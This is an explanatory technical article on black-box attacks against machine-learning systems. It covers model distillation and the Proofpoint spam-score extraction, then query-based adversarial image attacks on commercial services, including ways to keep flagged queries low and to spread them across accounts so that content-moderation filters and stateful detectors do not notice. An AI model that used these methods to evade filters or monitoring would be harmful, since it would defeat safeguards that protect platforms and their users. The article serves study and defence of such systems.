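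Competitors can profit from a language model without its weights by training their own model on its responses, a form of extraction known as distillation. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) consider the greatest threat to be distillers who target one valuable skill, such as mathematical reasoning or coding, and spread their queries over hundreds of accounts. Anthropic has reported large campaigns of this kind against its own models.

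Providers can make responses less useful for training, but this also makes them worse for honest customers. Watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in the responses, can help prove that a rival trained on them but don't prevent the training. Diao and colleagues propose changing only how requests are assigned the random numbers a model uses to generate responses. Normally every request gets its own. Under their scheme, requests with similar meanings from different accounts share random numbers, while repeated requests from one account still get independent ones.

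The effect is easiest to see in the simplified case of a generator that takes no prompt. Every account receives the same sequence of outputs, so a distiller who sends 100 requests from each of 50 accounts collects 100 different outputs instead of 5,000. A customer with one account gets outputs as varied as before. With real prompts the sharing is less complete, but in experiments on images, mathematics and code, models trained on the shared responses performed worse. The distiller can still make progress by sending more requests from each account, though this takes longer or makes the accounts easier to notice.

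## The copied Proofpoint spam score

In 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers of the consultancy Silent Break Security copied part of Email Protection, an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. Unlike the commercial services in the previous section, the filter didn't return predictions on purpose, but it left scores in email headers, the technical lines at the top of a message that most mail programs hide. Pearce and Landers trained a surrogate on these scores and used it to find out which words made an email look safer.

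In *42*, a talk at the DerbyCon security conference on 7 September, Landers and Pearce (2019) discussed what machine learning could do for red teams, who test an organisation's defences by attacking them. Their code went online two days later, according to *Proof-Pudding*, Ecosyste.ms' index entry for the public repository. Pearce and Landers (2019) write in the repository's introduction, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, that they designed the code to attack Proofpoint's scoring system by stealing scored data sets and creating a "copy-cat model".

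Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of security flaws, listed the flaw as CVE-2019-20634 on 30 March 2020. Proofpoint accepted that its headers revealed scores but disputed how much an attacker could do with them.

### How an outsider could see the scores

Email Protection checks a message before it reaches the customer's own mail server. It can add a header with the details of its spam analysis, which customers mostly use to see the scores in other software. The header is meant for the customer, but an outsider could get it back by writing to an address that didn't exist:

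1. The filter scored the message, added the header and passed the message on.
2. The customer's mail server found no such recipient and sent a bounce message to the sender.
3. The bounce message included the original header, with the scores.

NCC Group, a security consultancy, found in tests that 42% of the Fortune 500 accepted messages to non-existent recipients and 31% sent automated replies. The sender usually got the original message back as an attachment. These companies used many different filters, so the figures don't show how many Proofpoint customers leaked scores.

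NCC Group's testers received no response when a filter stopped one of their test messages, so a bounce from the customer's server also showed that the message had got past the filter. An attacker who relied on bounces would therefore have collected few scores for the worst spam, unless the customer had set the filter to mark spam instead of stopping it.

Someone with a mailbox behind the filter, as Lowd and Meek assumed an attacker would have, could presumably read the header without a bounced email. The public accounts don't make clear whether Pearce and Landers used bounces or a mailbox. Proofpoint assumed bounces in its reply. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a US non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records only that they sent many emails through the system and collected the scores from the headers.

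### From scored emails to a copy

The ATLAS entry is the most detailed public account of the method. The header contained several scores, and the researchers used simple correlations to choose "mlxlogscore", which reflected an email's overall safety and was related to the scores for spam and phishing. It generally ranged from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages, the opposite of the spam scores in earlier sections.

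They then trained a neural network to predict this score from a "bag of words", a representation that records which words an email contains but ignores their order. Once the predictions are good enough, the attacker can add a word to a message on their own computer and see how the predicted score changes. In an invented example, a copy might give these results:

| Message | Predicted score | Change |
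|---|---|---|
| Original | 420 | |
| With word A | 510 | +90 |
| With word B | 405 | −15 |
| With word C | 450 | +30 |
| With words A and C | 515 | +95 |

The effects of A and C don't simply add up, because a neural network can learn that one word matters less when another is present. An attacker could run this test on 20,000 words without sending any emails, whereas Lowd and Meek's attacker needed thousands of test messages to find good words.

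A copy based only on the words in emails can also be wrong about why an email is rated safe. Suppose that many of the safest emails in the training data come from one newsletter, and that the real filter rates them as safe because of their sender. The copy may instead link safety to a word that appears in every issue, and adding that word to spam would have no effect on the real filter. The attacker therefore has to test the words the copy rates as safe against the real filter.

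According to MITRE, Pearce and Landers found words that raised or lowered the score, then created malicious emails that received better scores from the real system. Neither the talk's abstract nor the repository's introduction gives the number of emails or the accuracy of the copy, and the ATLAS entry doesn't give the size of the improvement. The repository is 20.1 MB, which suggests a fairly small data set. The only published evidence of the copy's quality is therefore the report that the words found with it worked on the real system.

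### Proofpoint's reply

In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint argued that the attack depended on assumptions that did not hold for most customers. The score came from MLX, a spam engine that most customers used alongside a newer one, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service (SCSS).

| Proofpoint's point | How it limits the attack | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The copied score was an interim one, which the product did not use directly to block spam | A better score did not guarantee delivery | How much the score affected the final decision indirectly |
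| Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes | What the copy had learned could go out of date | How much the effect of a word changed from one update to the next |
| SCSS updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient | A copy trained on one batch of emails would not match it | How customers without SCSS would fare |
| Bounces came from other mail systems, and a feature called recipient verification prevented them | Outsiders could not get the scores back this way | People with a mailbox behind the filter |
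| MLX detected only spam, while other components handled viruses and malware | Dangerous attachments still faced other checks | Unwanted emails without malware |

The five-minute updates would not necessarily prevent an attacker from copying the score. An attacker who sent one email a second for three hours would collect 10,800 scores while Proofpoint updated its rules 36 times. If each update changed the effects of many common words, the data would be a confusing mix of scores from 36 different filters. But if most updates added rules against particular new spam campaigns, the effects of ordinary words might hardly change. Proofpoint wrote that it updated its "rules" every five minutes, not that it retrained MLX that often. SCSS is a stronger obstacle because its scoring varies by recipient as well as over time.

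Proofpoint rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, or "low", under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the same score, along with 4.3, or "medium", under the older version 2.0.

Proofpoint counted a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so its low rating covers the leaked scores but not any spam they might help deliver. This is defensible, since CVSS defines integrity as the trustworthiness of a system's information, and an extra spam email doesn't corrupt that information. But in Barreno and colleagues' taxonomy, spam that passes as harmless is the standard example of an integrity violation. Adding a small loss of integrity to Proofpoint's other ratings would raise the score to 4.8, or "medium".

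Fixing the flaw was also up to customers, because both remedies Proofpoint offered were settings for them to change. The company wrote that the flaw affected all versions, although OpenCVE (2020), a copy of the catalogue, lists the product as affected "through 2019-09-08", the day after the talk, which might suggest that a later version was safe.

### Did the emails get through?

None of these accounts documents a malicious email reaching an inbox through a fully configured Proofpoint system, but some describe the attack as a complete success. MITRE's ATLAS entry says the emails received better scores from the real system, "hence bypassing it". AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, goes further and describes the emails as "going undetected by the system". It also says the filter labels an email as spam if its overall score is too low, which is hard to reconcile with Proofpoint's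 statement that the copied score did not directly block anything.

MITRE words the official catalogue entry, *CVE-2019-20634*, more cautiously. It writes that an attacker can craft emails that receive preferable scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails", which leaves open whether any arrived.

These records share a source, so they don't confirm one another. AVID classes its entry as an ATLAS case study. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of ATLAS, lists Pearce and Landers as the people who reported the case. It cites the CVE entry as its source, but that entry contains no claim that anyone evaded the filter.

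MITRE developed the Threat Matrix with Microsoft. Microsoft wrote in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) that the two organisations had vetted the attacks in the matrix as effective against production systems. That gives MITRE's account some support, but "effective" could mean that an attack on a spam filter improved a score or that it got an email delivered.

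Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, side with Proofpoint, judging that the system as a whole remained functional and at low risk because the researchers had not attacked its other parts. But their evidence is Proofpoint's own reply, so this isn't an independent finding.

Both sides agree about the leak. The claim that the copy helped produce better-scoring emails is also credible, since Proofpoint didn't deny it and, in its severity rating, marked the report as confirmed and the attack code as functional. Better scores might well have let more spam reach the inboxes of customers who relied on MLX alone. Nobody has published a test of whether the same was true for customers who also used SCSS. There is no sign that criminals used the method, and PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, classes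 the case as an exercise.

### What each fix breaks

Removing the score from the header takes away data an attacker could use to train a copy of the model. The attacker can still learn whether a message passes, but copying a model from labels alone takes many more queries. In the slides for *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a later talk for red teams, Pearce and Severi rank a bare label as good for an attacker, a label with a score as better, and scores for several classes as best. They recommend looking for such numbers in email headers and name Proofpoint's as an example. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* asks developers whether their model returns raw confidence scores that someone could record and duplicate.

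Recipient verification leaves the score in the header but stops outsiders from receiving it in bounced messages. The filter no longer passes on messages to invalid addresses, so the customer's server has nothing to bounce. Proofpoint recommended this setting and called removing the header optional. Removing the header protects against more attackers, however, because it also works against people who have a mailbox behind the filter. Proofpoint said that removing it would not make the product less effective, though customers would no longer see the scores in their other software.

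Frequent updates to the original model make the copy less accurate. Raff and colleagues recommend limiting how long an attack stays useful, and suggest that even retraining every three months can greatly reduce its success. But an attacker who can still collect scores can keep retraining the copy, so updates work best once the leak is closed.

When a filter combines several detectors, a better score from one of them doesn't ensure that an email is delivered. An attacker can't use a copy of MLX to predict how another detector will score the sender or the links. Proofpoint's current model card for its threat protection lists sender reputation, web addresses and delivery signals among the data it uses, and a bag of words would capture none of these well.

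The benefit of a second detector depends on how the system combines the two results. Suppose each detector independently misses 20% of an attacker's emails. If the system blocks an email when either detector flags it, 4% get through. If it accepts an email when either detector passes it, 36% get through, so adding the second detector helps the attacker.

### Similar leaks in malware detectors

Researchers found a system of the more dangerous kind in an antivirus product from Cylance. According to the ATLAS entry on the case, they read the company's patents and public talks, then turned on the product's detailed logs, which showed how it scored the reputation of files. They used these scores to work out which attributes made a file look more or less trustworthy. They also found a second model whose approval overrode the main model's verdict, so they added attributes of known harmless files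 to malware, and the product accepted it.

Raff and colleagues call this a rediscovery of the good-word attack on spam filters. They consider it more serious than the Proofpoint case because anyone could obtain the product and study it at home. This is one of the few cases where they recommend making the model itself harder to fool, which they otherwise consider too costly for most companies.

A product can also leak which features its model uses. The antivirus company Kaspersky's detector extracted features from each file on the user's computer and sent them to a classifier in the cloud. MITRE records that researchers reverse-engineered the local software to learn which features the classifier used. They then had the product label malicious and harmless files, trained a surrogate on the labels, and altered malware until the surrogate accepted it, leaving the malicious payload intact. Most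 of the altered files also evaded the real detector. Hiding the scores would not have stopped this attack, because the researchers needed only the labels and knowledge of the features.

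## Finding adversarial images with scores or labels alone

Papernot and colleagues fooled image classifiers by training a surrogate and relying on transfer. An attacker can also search for adversarial images by querying the target directly, changing an image slightly and using each answer to choose the next change. This doesn't depend on two models making the same mistakes, but it requires new queries for every image.

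### Adversarial images and distance limits

An adversarial image is an image altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still recognise what it shows. Researchers usually limit the distance between the original and the altered version instead of asking people to check every image. They count an attack as successful only if the altered image stays within this limit.

These experiments mostly use two measures of distance. They treat an image as a list of brightness values, three for each pixel, scaled from 0 to 1. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any one value, and the $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes only three values, by 0.03, −0.03 and 0.01, the $\ell_\infty$ distance is 0.03 and the $\ell_2$ distance is about 0.044.

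Many of the experiments below use photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, a photograph has 150,528 values. An $\ell_2$ distance of 10 spread evenly over these values changes each by about 0.026, or 7 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, which is much harder.

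### Estimating slopes from scores

If a service returns scores, the attacker can measure how the score for the correct label responds to small changes. Let $f(x)$ be that score for the image $x$, and let $u$ be a direction, a list that sets how much to change each value. The attacker queries the target with the image moved a small distance $h$ along $u$, and again with the image moved the same distance the opposite way. The two scores give the slope along $u$:

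$$g \approx \frac{f(x + hu) - f(x - hu)}{2h}$$

Suppose $h$ is 0.01 and the score for "cat" is 0.712 after the forward step and 0.700 after the backward one. The slope is 0.012 / 0.02 = 0.6, so moving the image 0.1 backwards should lower the score by about 0.06. The attacker makes this move, measures the slope again and repeats until another label scores higher than "cat".

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this formula in *ZOO*, which showed that an attacker could fool large image classifiers without a surrogate. ZOO measures the slope for one brightness value at a time. A full set of slopes for an image of 299 by 299 pixels would take 536,406 queries, so ZOO tests a random batch of values, adjusts them and moves on to another batch. It made the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 mislabel about 89% of the test images, but used up to 384,000 queries on each.

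Later attacks saved queries by measuring slopes along random directions that change every value at once. The attacker draws $n$ such directions $u_i$, measures the slope $g_i$ along each, and averages the directions in proportion to their slopes:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,u_i$$

Each pair of queries still yields only one number, so a random direction is no more informative than a single pixel. The attack needs fewer queries because it acts on a rough estimate of the gradient instead of a complete one. With 50 random directions and an image of 268,203 values, the estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient (the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.014), but moving against it usually lowers the score. Each step also changes the whole image, which suits an $\ell_\infty$ limit, because changing every value by 0.03 uses no more of the limit than changing one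 value by that amount.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels usually can't tell how a small change to an image affects the model's scores, because the label stays the same. Small changes can flip the label at the decision boundary, so the attacker has to find the boundary first.

The attacker starts with the original image, such as a photo of a cat, and any image that the classifier labels differently, such as a photo of a dog. Blends of the two in different proportions form a line that crosses the classifier's decision boundary somewhere. The attacker finds the crossing by bisection, the repeated halving that Lowd and Meek used, and ten queries narrow the segment by a factor of 1,024. The image at the crossing is usually a visible mixture of cat and dog, and the rest of the attack brings it closer to the cat.

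Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced a search that uses only the classifier's labels, not its scores, in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Their Boundary Attack takes a small random step sideways from a misclassified image, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the result if the classifier still gets it wrong. Most of its random steps achieve little. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) report in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small adversarial changes reliably.

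In *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2020), Chen, Jordan and Wainwright replaced the blind steps with an estimate of which way the boundary faces. The attacker moves a boundary image slightly in $n$ random directions $r_i$ and records $z_i = 1$ if the classifier gets the new image wrong and $z_i = -1$ if it gets it right. The estimate is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,r_i$$

For example, suppose an image has two values and the classifier errs whenever the first one rises.

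| Direction tried | Classifier's answer | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | Wrong (+1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | Right (−1) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | Wrong (+1) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | Right (−1) | (0.8, 0.6) |

The average is (0.7, −0.1), close to the correct direction, (1, 0). The attacker steps in the average direction into the misclassified region, then bisects back towards the original image, usually reaching the boundary at a point closer to the original than before.

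Debenedetti and colleagues compared the two attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier. The Boundary Attack needed a median of 4,555 queries to bring the median $\ell_2$ distance down to 10, while HopSkipJump needed 1,752. HopSkipJump used 93% of its queries to test nearby images like those in the table.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2020) returned to using scores, but without estimating gradients, so a defence can't stop it merely by making gradients useless. The attack picks a square at random, shifts the colours inside it as far as the limit allows, and keeps the change if the scores move closer to a misclassification. Against an undefended ResNet-50, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05, it succeeded on every image and needed 73 queries on average.

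RayS (2020) applies a similar idea to labels. It considers only directions in which every value goes up or down by the same amount, so the attacker only chooses a sign for each value. RayS reverses the signs in one block of the image and sends one query to check whether the new direction reaches the boundary sooner. If it does, RayS bisects to measure the new distance. The blocks get smaller as the attack proceeds. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, RayS needed 328 queries to reach a median $\ell_\infty$ distance of 8/255, or about 0.031, while HopSkipJump needed 3,591.

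### Early attacks on Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision

Researchers tried these searches on commercial services soon after developing them. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because both the attacks and the services have changed.

In *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Bhagoji, He and colleagues attacked a content-moderation model from Clarifai, an image-recognition company. The model returned scores for categories such as "safe", "drug" and "gore". The researchers estimated slopes for random groups of pixels instead of single pixels. In their published example, the model rated a photograph of drugs and a syringe as "drug" with a score of 0.99. After 192 queries and changes of up to 32 brightness steps out of 255, it rated the picture as "safe" with a score of 0.96, although a person could still see what was in it. This single example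 is little evidence of how often the attack works.

Google Cloud Vision was a harder target because it returned scores only for a varying list of top labels, and the scores weren't probabilities. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues tried to make it label a picture of skiers as "dog". "Dog" was not among the labels for the original picture, so they had no score to increase. Instead, they started with a photograph of a dog and gradually changed it into the picture of the skiers while keeping "dog" on the list. The attack worked, but it was again demonstrated on only one picture.

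They measured success rates on Inception-v3 instead, using targeted attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05.

| Information returned | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Only the top score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Only the label | 90% | 2.7 million |

By these figures, a targeted attack needed more than 200 times as many queries when the scores were hidden. The gap has since narrowed considerably, at least for untargeted attacks.

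### Label-only attacks in 2026

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DPAttack, which extends RayS mainly by improving the starting direction. Attacks usually start with random noise, another photograph or the same change to every pixel. DPAttack starts with noise that imitates the original photograph by varying more at the spatial frequencies where the photograph varies more, and generating this noise takes no queries. The attack then reverses whole runs of identical signs together to keep the pattern intact.

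On ResNet-50, this starting direction typically reached the boundary at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.069, compared with 0.34 for random noise and 0.53 for RayS. With a limit of 0.05, the search then typically has to reduce the distance by only about 0.02.

Liu and colleagues think this works because classifiers are most sensitive at the frequencies where photographs vary most. In the brightness channel, they found a correlation between sensitivity and variation of 0.81 for a vision transformer (a newer type of network), but only 0.03 for ResNet-50. The attack also works well on ResNet-50, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

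The table shows the percentage of 200 ImageNet photographs on which each attack fooled ResNet-50 within the query limit. ADBA is a 2025 variant of RayS, and the DPAttack figures are for the version that adapts to each image.

| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55 |
| 100 | 15 | 25 | 49.5 | 66 |
| 500 | 20.5 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
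| 5,000 | 21 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

DPAttack's advantage is large at 50 or 100 queries and disappears by 5,000. The HopSkipJump column probably makes that attack look worse than it is. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, also on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump got half of its images within a stricter limit of 0.031 using about 3,600 queries. The column's 21% success rate at 0.05 after 5,000 queries is hard to reconcile with that result unless the settings differed.

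Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, again with a limit of 0.05. To save money, they compared DPAttack only with ADBA.

| Service | ADBA: success | DPAttack: success | DPAttack: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 100% | 23 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 100% | 21 |
| Tencent | 33% | 75% | 23 |
| Baidu | 65% | 90% | 21 |

The medians cover only successful attacks. The attacks were also untargeted, so any wrong label counted, which is much easier than making Google's service label a picture of skiers as a dog. Still, an attacker who only wants to avoid the correct label can apparently do so on current services with about 20 queries and no scores.

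Targeted attacks still need many more queries than untargeted ones. In September 2026, Yuan, Shen and colleagues published *GuidedRay*, which focuses on finding a direction that reaches the target class at all. The attacker takes a photograph of the target class, rotates it, crops it or adds noise, and marks each pixel value as plus or minus depending on whether it is higher or lower than in the original image. These signs form a candidate direction. The attacker tests each candidate with one query and starts RayS from the first one that reaches the target class.

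Using a photograph of the target class matters most when there are many classes. On ImageNet, about 10% of directions derived from such a photograph reached the target class somewhere along their length, compared with 0.5% of directions derived from other photographs.

Yuan and colleagues report the following success rates for targeted attacks:

| Data set | $\ell_\infty$ limit | GuidedRay, 500 queries | GuidedRay, 5,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 5,000 queries |
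|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.03 | 14.4% | 81.0% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.03 | 2.3% | 30.4% | 16.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.2 | 17.1% | 40.2% | 35.5% |

The ImageNet limit allows changes of up to 51 brightness steps out of 255, so the results are weak evidence of how well the attack works with subtle alterations. The ImageNet success rate after 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4% with 30 photographs of the target class instead of one.

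*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to make the changes harder to see. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from that list. The attack searches for changes to the list, reconstructs an image from both the changed and unchanged versions, and adds the difference between the two images to the original photograph. Flaws in the reconstructions largely cancel out, so the photograph keeps its fine detail. After 5,000 queries, the altered images scored above 0.99 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

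Khine and colleagues also claim that this method doubles the number of dimensions the attacker can search. Their proof covers the differences between all possible pairs of reconstructions, but an attack on one photograph fixes one member of the pair, so the attacker gains no extra dimensions.

These three papers are too new to have had much independent checking. *GuidedRay* and *Latent Geometric Chords* are preprints. In all three, the researchers who proposed the new attack also ran the older attacks it beat.

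### Adversarial training

The most established way to make the model itself harder to fool is adversarial training, which Papernot and colleagues tested on their digit classifier. In the standard version, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), each training step has two parts. The defender first searches for the change $\delta$ within a limit $\varepsilon$ that most increases the model's error on a training image. They then adjust the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. The aim is

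$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x + \delta), y) \right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ measures the error, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ with labels $y$. The defender can calculate gradients directly, so the search for $\delta$ takes no queries, but it makes training several times slower.

Adversarial training also makes the model less accurate on unaltered images. The largest CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues trained this way classified 87% of them correctly, compared with 95% for the same network with ordinary training. Under their strongest attack, the adversarially trained network still classified about 46% of images correctly.

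Adversarially trained models resist the 2026 attacks much better than ordinary ones. Yuan and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 models, one with standard adversarial training and the other with TRADES, a variant that penalises the model for giving different outputs for the original and altered images. After 5,000 queries, GuidedRay's targeted attacks succeeded on 5.7% of images against each model, compared with 81.0% against the undefended one. HopSkipJump's success rates were 1.2% and 1.3%.

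Untargeted attacks do better. Within 1,000 queries, the two versions of DPAttack fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet model on 48.5% and 50.5% of images, and a CIFAR-10 model on 21.0% and 22.5%. RayS, which is six years older, reached 44.5% and 20.5% on the same models. Each test used only 200 images, so differences this small could be due to chance. The new attacks need far fewer queries than older ones to fool ordinary models, but they don't clearly fool adversarially trained models more often.

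Khine and colleagues claim success against adversarially trained models too. All these results, like those of Papernot and colleagues, depend on how large the allowed changes are.

### What a query costs

All the comparisons so far treat queries as equally expensive. That is reasonable for a labelling service that charges per image, but Debenedetti and colleagues argue that it is wrong for a system meant to keep harmful content out. If someone uploads a holiday photograph to a social network, nothing happens. If they upload a picture that the filter flags as pornographic, they may lose their account. An attacker's cost is therefore

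$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number that the filter flags, $c_0$ is the basic cost of a query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one.

One estimate, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, is that a flagged query hinders an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a harmless one. Facebook, for example, restricted accounts for a day after seven violations but allowed 1,000 photographs in one album.

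Existing attacks do badly by this measure because at least half of their queries get flagged. Score-based attacks do even worse, since they start from the forbidden image and nearly every query is flagged until they succeed. A transfer attack needs no flagged queries if the attacker already has a suitable surrogate model, but training a surrogate on the target's answers requires some flagged queries.

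The original label-only attacks rank the same when only flagged queries are counted, but the gap between HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack grows. HopSkipJump goes from using 2.6 times fewer queries to 4 times fewer, because 84% of the Boundary Attack's queries are flagged. The ranking changes when the attacks are redesigned to avoid flags.

The redesign changes how the attack searches for the boundary. Bisection tests points on both sides of it, so about half of its queries are flagged. An attacker can instead move from the harmless image towards the forbidden one in small steps and stop at the first flagged query. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which you can drop an egg without breaking it. Someone with only one egg has to try every floor from the bottom up. With two eggs, they can take large steps until the first one breaks, then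 small steps through the last interval.

| Method, with 1,000 possible positions | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 10 | About 5 |
| Single pass in small steps | Up to 1,000 | 1 |
| Large steps, then small steps | Up to about 63 | 2 |

This change most benefits an older attack, OPT. OPT estimates the boundary's direction by measuring how far away the boundary is along many random lines, which gives better estimates than HopSkipJump's yes-or-no tests but takes more queries. With the new search, each measurement requires only one flagged query. The researchers also modified HopSkipJump to estimate direction the way OPT does.

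The following table gives their results for ResNet-50 at an $\ell_2$ distance of 10. The last two columns are weighted totals calculated from their counts, with each query counting as 1 and each flagged query adding a further 1,000 or 10,000.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost at 1,000 | Cost at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 5.0 million | 49.8 million |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 3.8 million | 38.4 million |
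| Sign-OPT (a cheaper OPT) | 2,873 | 1,528 | 1.5 million | 15.3 million |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 1.0 million | 9.5 million |
| Redesigned OPT | About 1.7 million | 686 | 2.4 million | 8.5 million |
| Redesigned HopSkipJump | About 1.1 million | About 610 | 1.7 million | 7.2 million |

When only flagged queries are counted, the original OPT ranks last among the original attacks, while the redesigned OPT ranks ahead of the original HopSkipJump. But the redesigned attacks send over a million harmless queries to avoid a few hundred flagged ones. On these figures, redesigning HopSkipJump is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as a harmless one. That ratio is within the estimated range but far from certain.

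The trade-off is better for RayS, whose redesigned version reduced flagged queries from 244 to about 103 while raising the total only from 328 to about 390. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried it on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had labelled as unsafe. The redesigned attack needed 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for the original. With a limit of seven violations per account, that means 12 accounts instead of 25. The changes to the images were visible, partly because real services accept only whole brightness steps, which prevents finer adjustments.

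Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that harmless queries also add up for an attacker. On X (formerly Twitter), an account can post 2,400 times a day. They say the redesigned HopSkipJump sends around a million harmless queries for every 100 flagged ones, so an attacker would need about 10 accounts because of the flags and 400 because of the posting limit. The counts in the table above imply fewer than 200,000 harmless queries per 100 flagged ones, but sending those in a day would still take about 77 accounts, or fewer if the attacker were willing to wait longer.

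Their own method adapts to how much worse a flagged query is for the attacker than a harmless one. If it is nine times worse, the attacker tests a point one tenth of the way from the safe end of the interval instead of the midpoint. The search becomes bisection if both kinds of query are equally bad, and the single pass in small steps if only flagged queries matter. When estimating the boundary's direction, the attacker also moves the test images further into the safe region and gives more weight to the few that the filter flags.

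In a test where a flagged query counted 1,000 times as much as a harmless one toward a total limit of 250,000, these changes roughly halved the size of HopSkipJump's alterations. The median $\ell_2$ distance fell from 23.7 to 12.3 on one model and from 22.5 to 10.7 on another. Salmani and colleagues also report beating the redesigned HopSkipJump on the measure it was designed for, which counts only flagged queries.

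Even a much better attack may not be stealthy enough. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of evasion research, argues that a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender, who may then limit the attacker's queries, block the attacker or have a person review the queries.

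## Detecting probing from the stream of queries

A single probe usually looks harmless. A slightly altered photograph of a cat can look like an ordinary photograph, and a request for help with data analysis could come from any customer. Stateful detection therefore stores past queries and looks for suspicious patterns across them. The pattern depends on the attacker's goal. Someone searching for an adversarial image sends many versions of one picture, while someone copying a language model sends huge numbers of different prompts about a few subjects.

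### Why searches send near-identical images

An attacker measures a slope by querying two almost identical copies of an image. The last few blends in a bisection are also nearly the same, and HopSkipJump mostly tests small variations of one boundary image. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) write in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries.

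The newest label-only attacks need far fewer queries. DPAttack typically fooled commercial services with just over 20, so a detector would have to react within about that many to stop it. Similarity detection also does nothing against an attacker who already has a good surrogate model and crafts the images on it, because the target receives only the finished images.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed stateful detection for image classifiers in 2019. Their detector compresses every submitted image with an encoder, a network that gives similar pictures similar lists of numbers. It stores each account's lists separately and raises an alarm when an account's lists are too similar. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around the original version by dividing the queries among several accounts.

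Blacklight, from 2022, closes this gap by comparing each new image with earlier ones from all accounts. It stores fingerprints of the images instead of the images themselves. To make them, it rounds an image's brightness values, cuts the result into blocks and uses a hash function to turn each block into a short code. Identical blocks always get the same code, and different blocks almost never share one. Blacklight compares a random selection of the new image's codes with its database and flags the query if enough of them match those of an earlier image.

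The following invented images have only 12 brightness values each. The detector rounds each value down to a multiple of 50 and hashes blocks of four.

| Image | Brightness values | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52, 57, 61, 120 / 124, 131, 133, 90 / 88, 85, 30, 28 | 50, 50, 50, 100 / 100, 100, 100, 50 / 50, 50, 0, 0 |
| Probe | 55, 54, 64, 117 / 127, 128, 136, 93 / 85, 88, 33, 25 | 50, 50, 50, 100 / 100, 100, 100, 50 / 50, 50, 0, 0 |
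| Unrelated picture | 140, 12, 75, 33 / 210, 205, 160, 49 / 15, 98, 101, 180 | 100, 0, 50, 0 / 200, 200, 150, 0 / 0, 50, 100, 150 |

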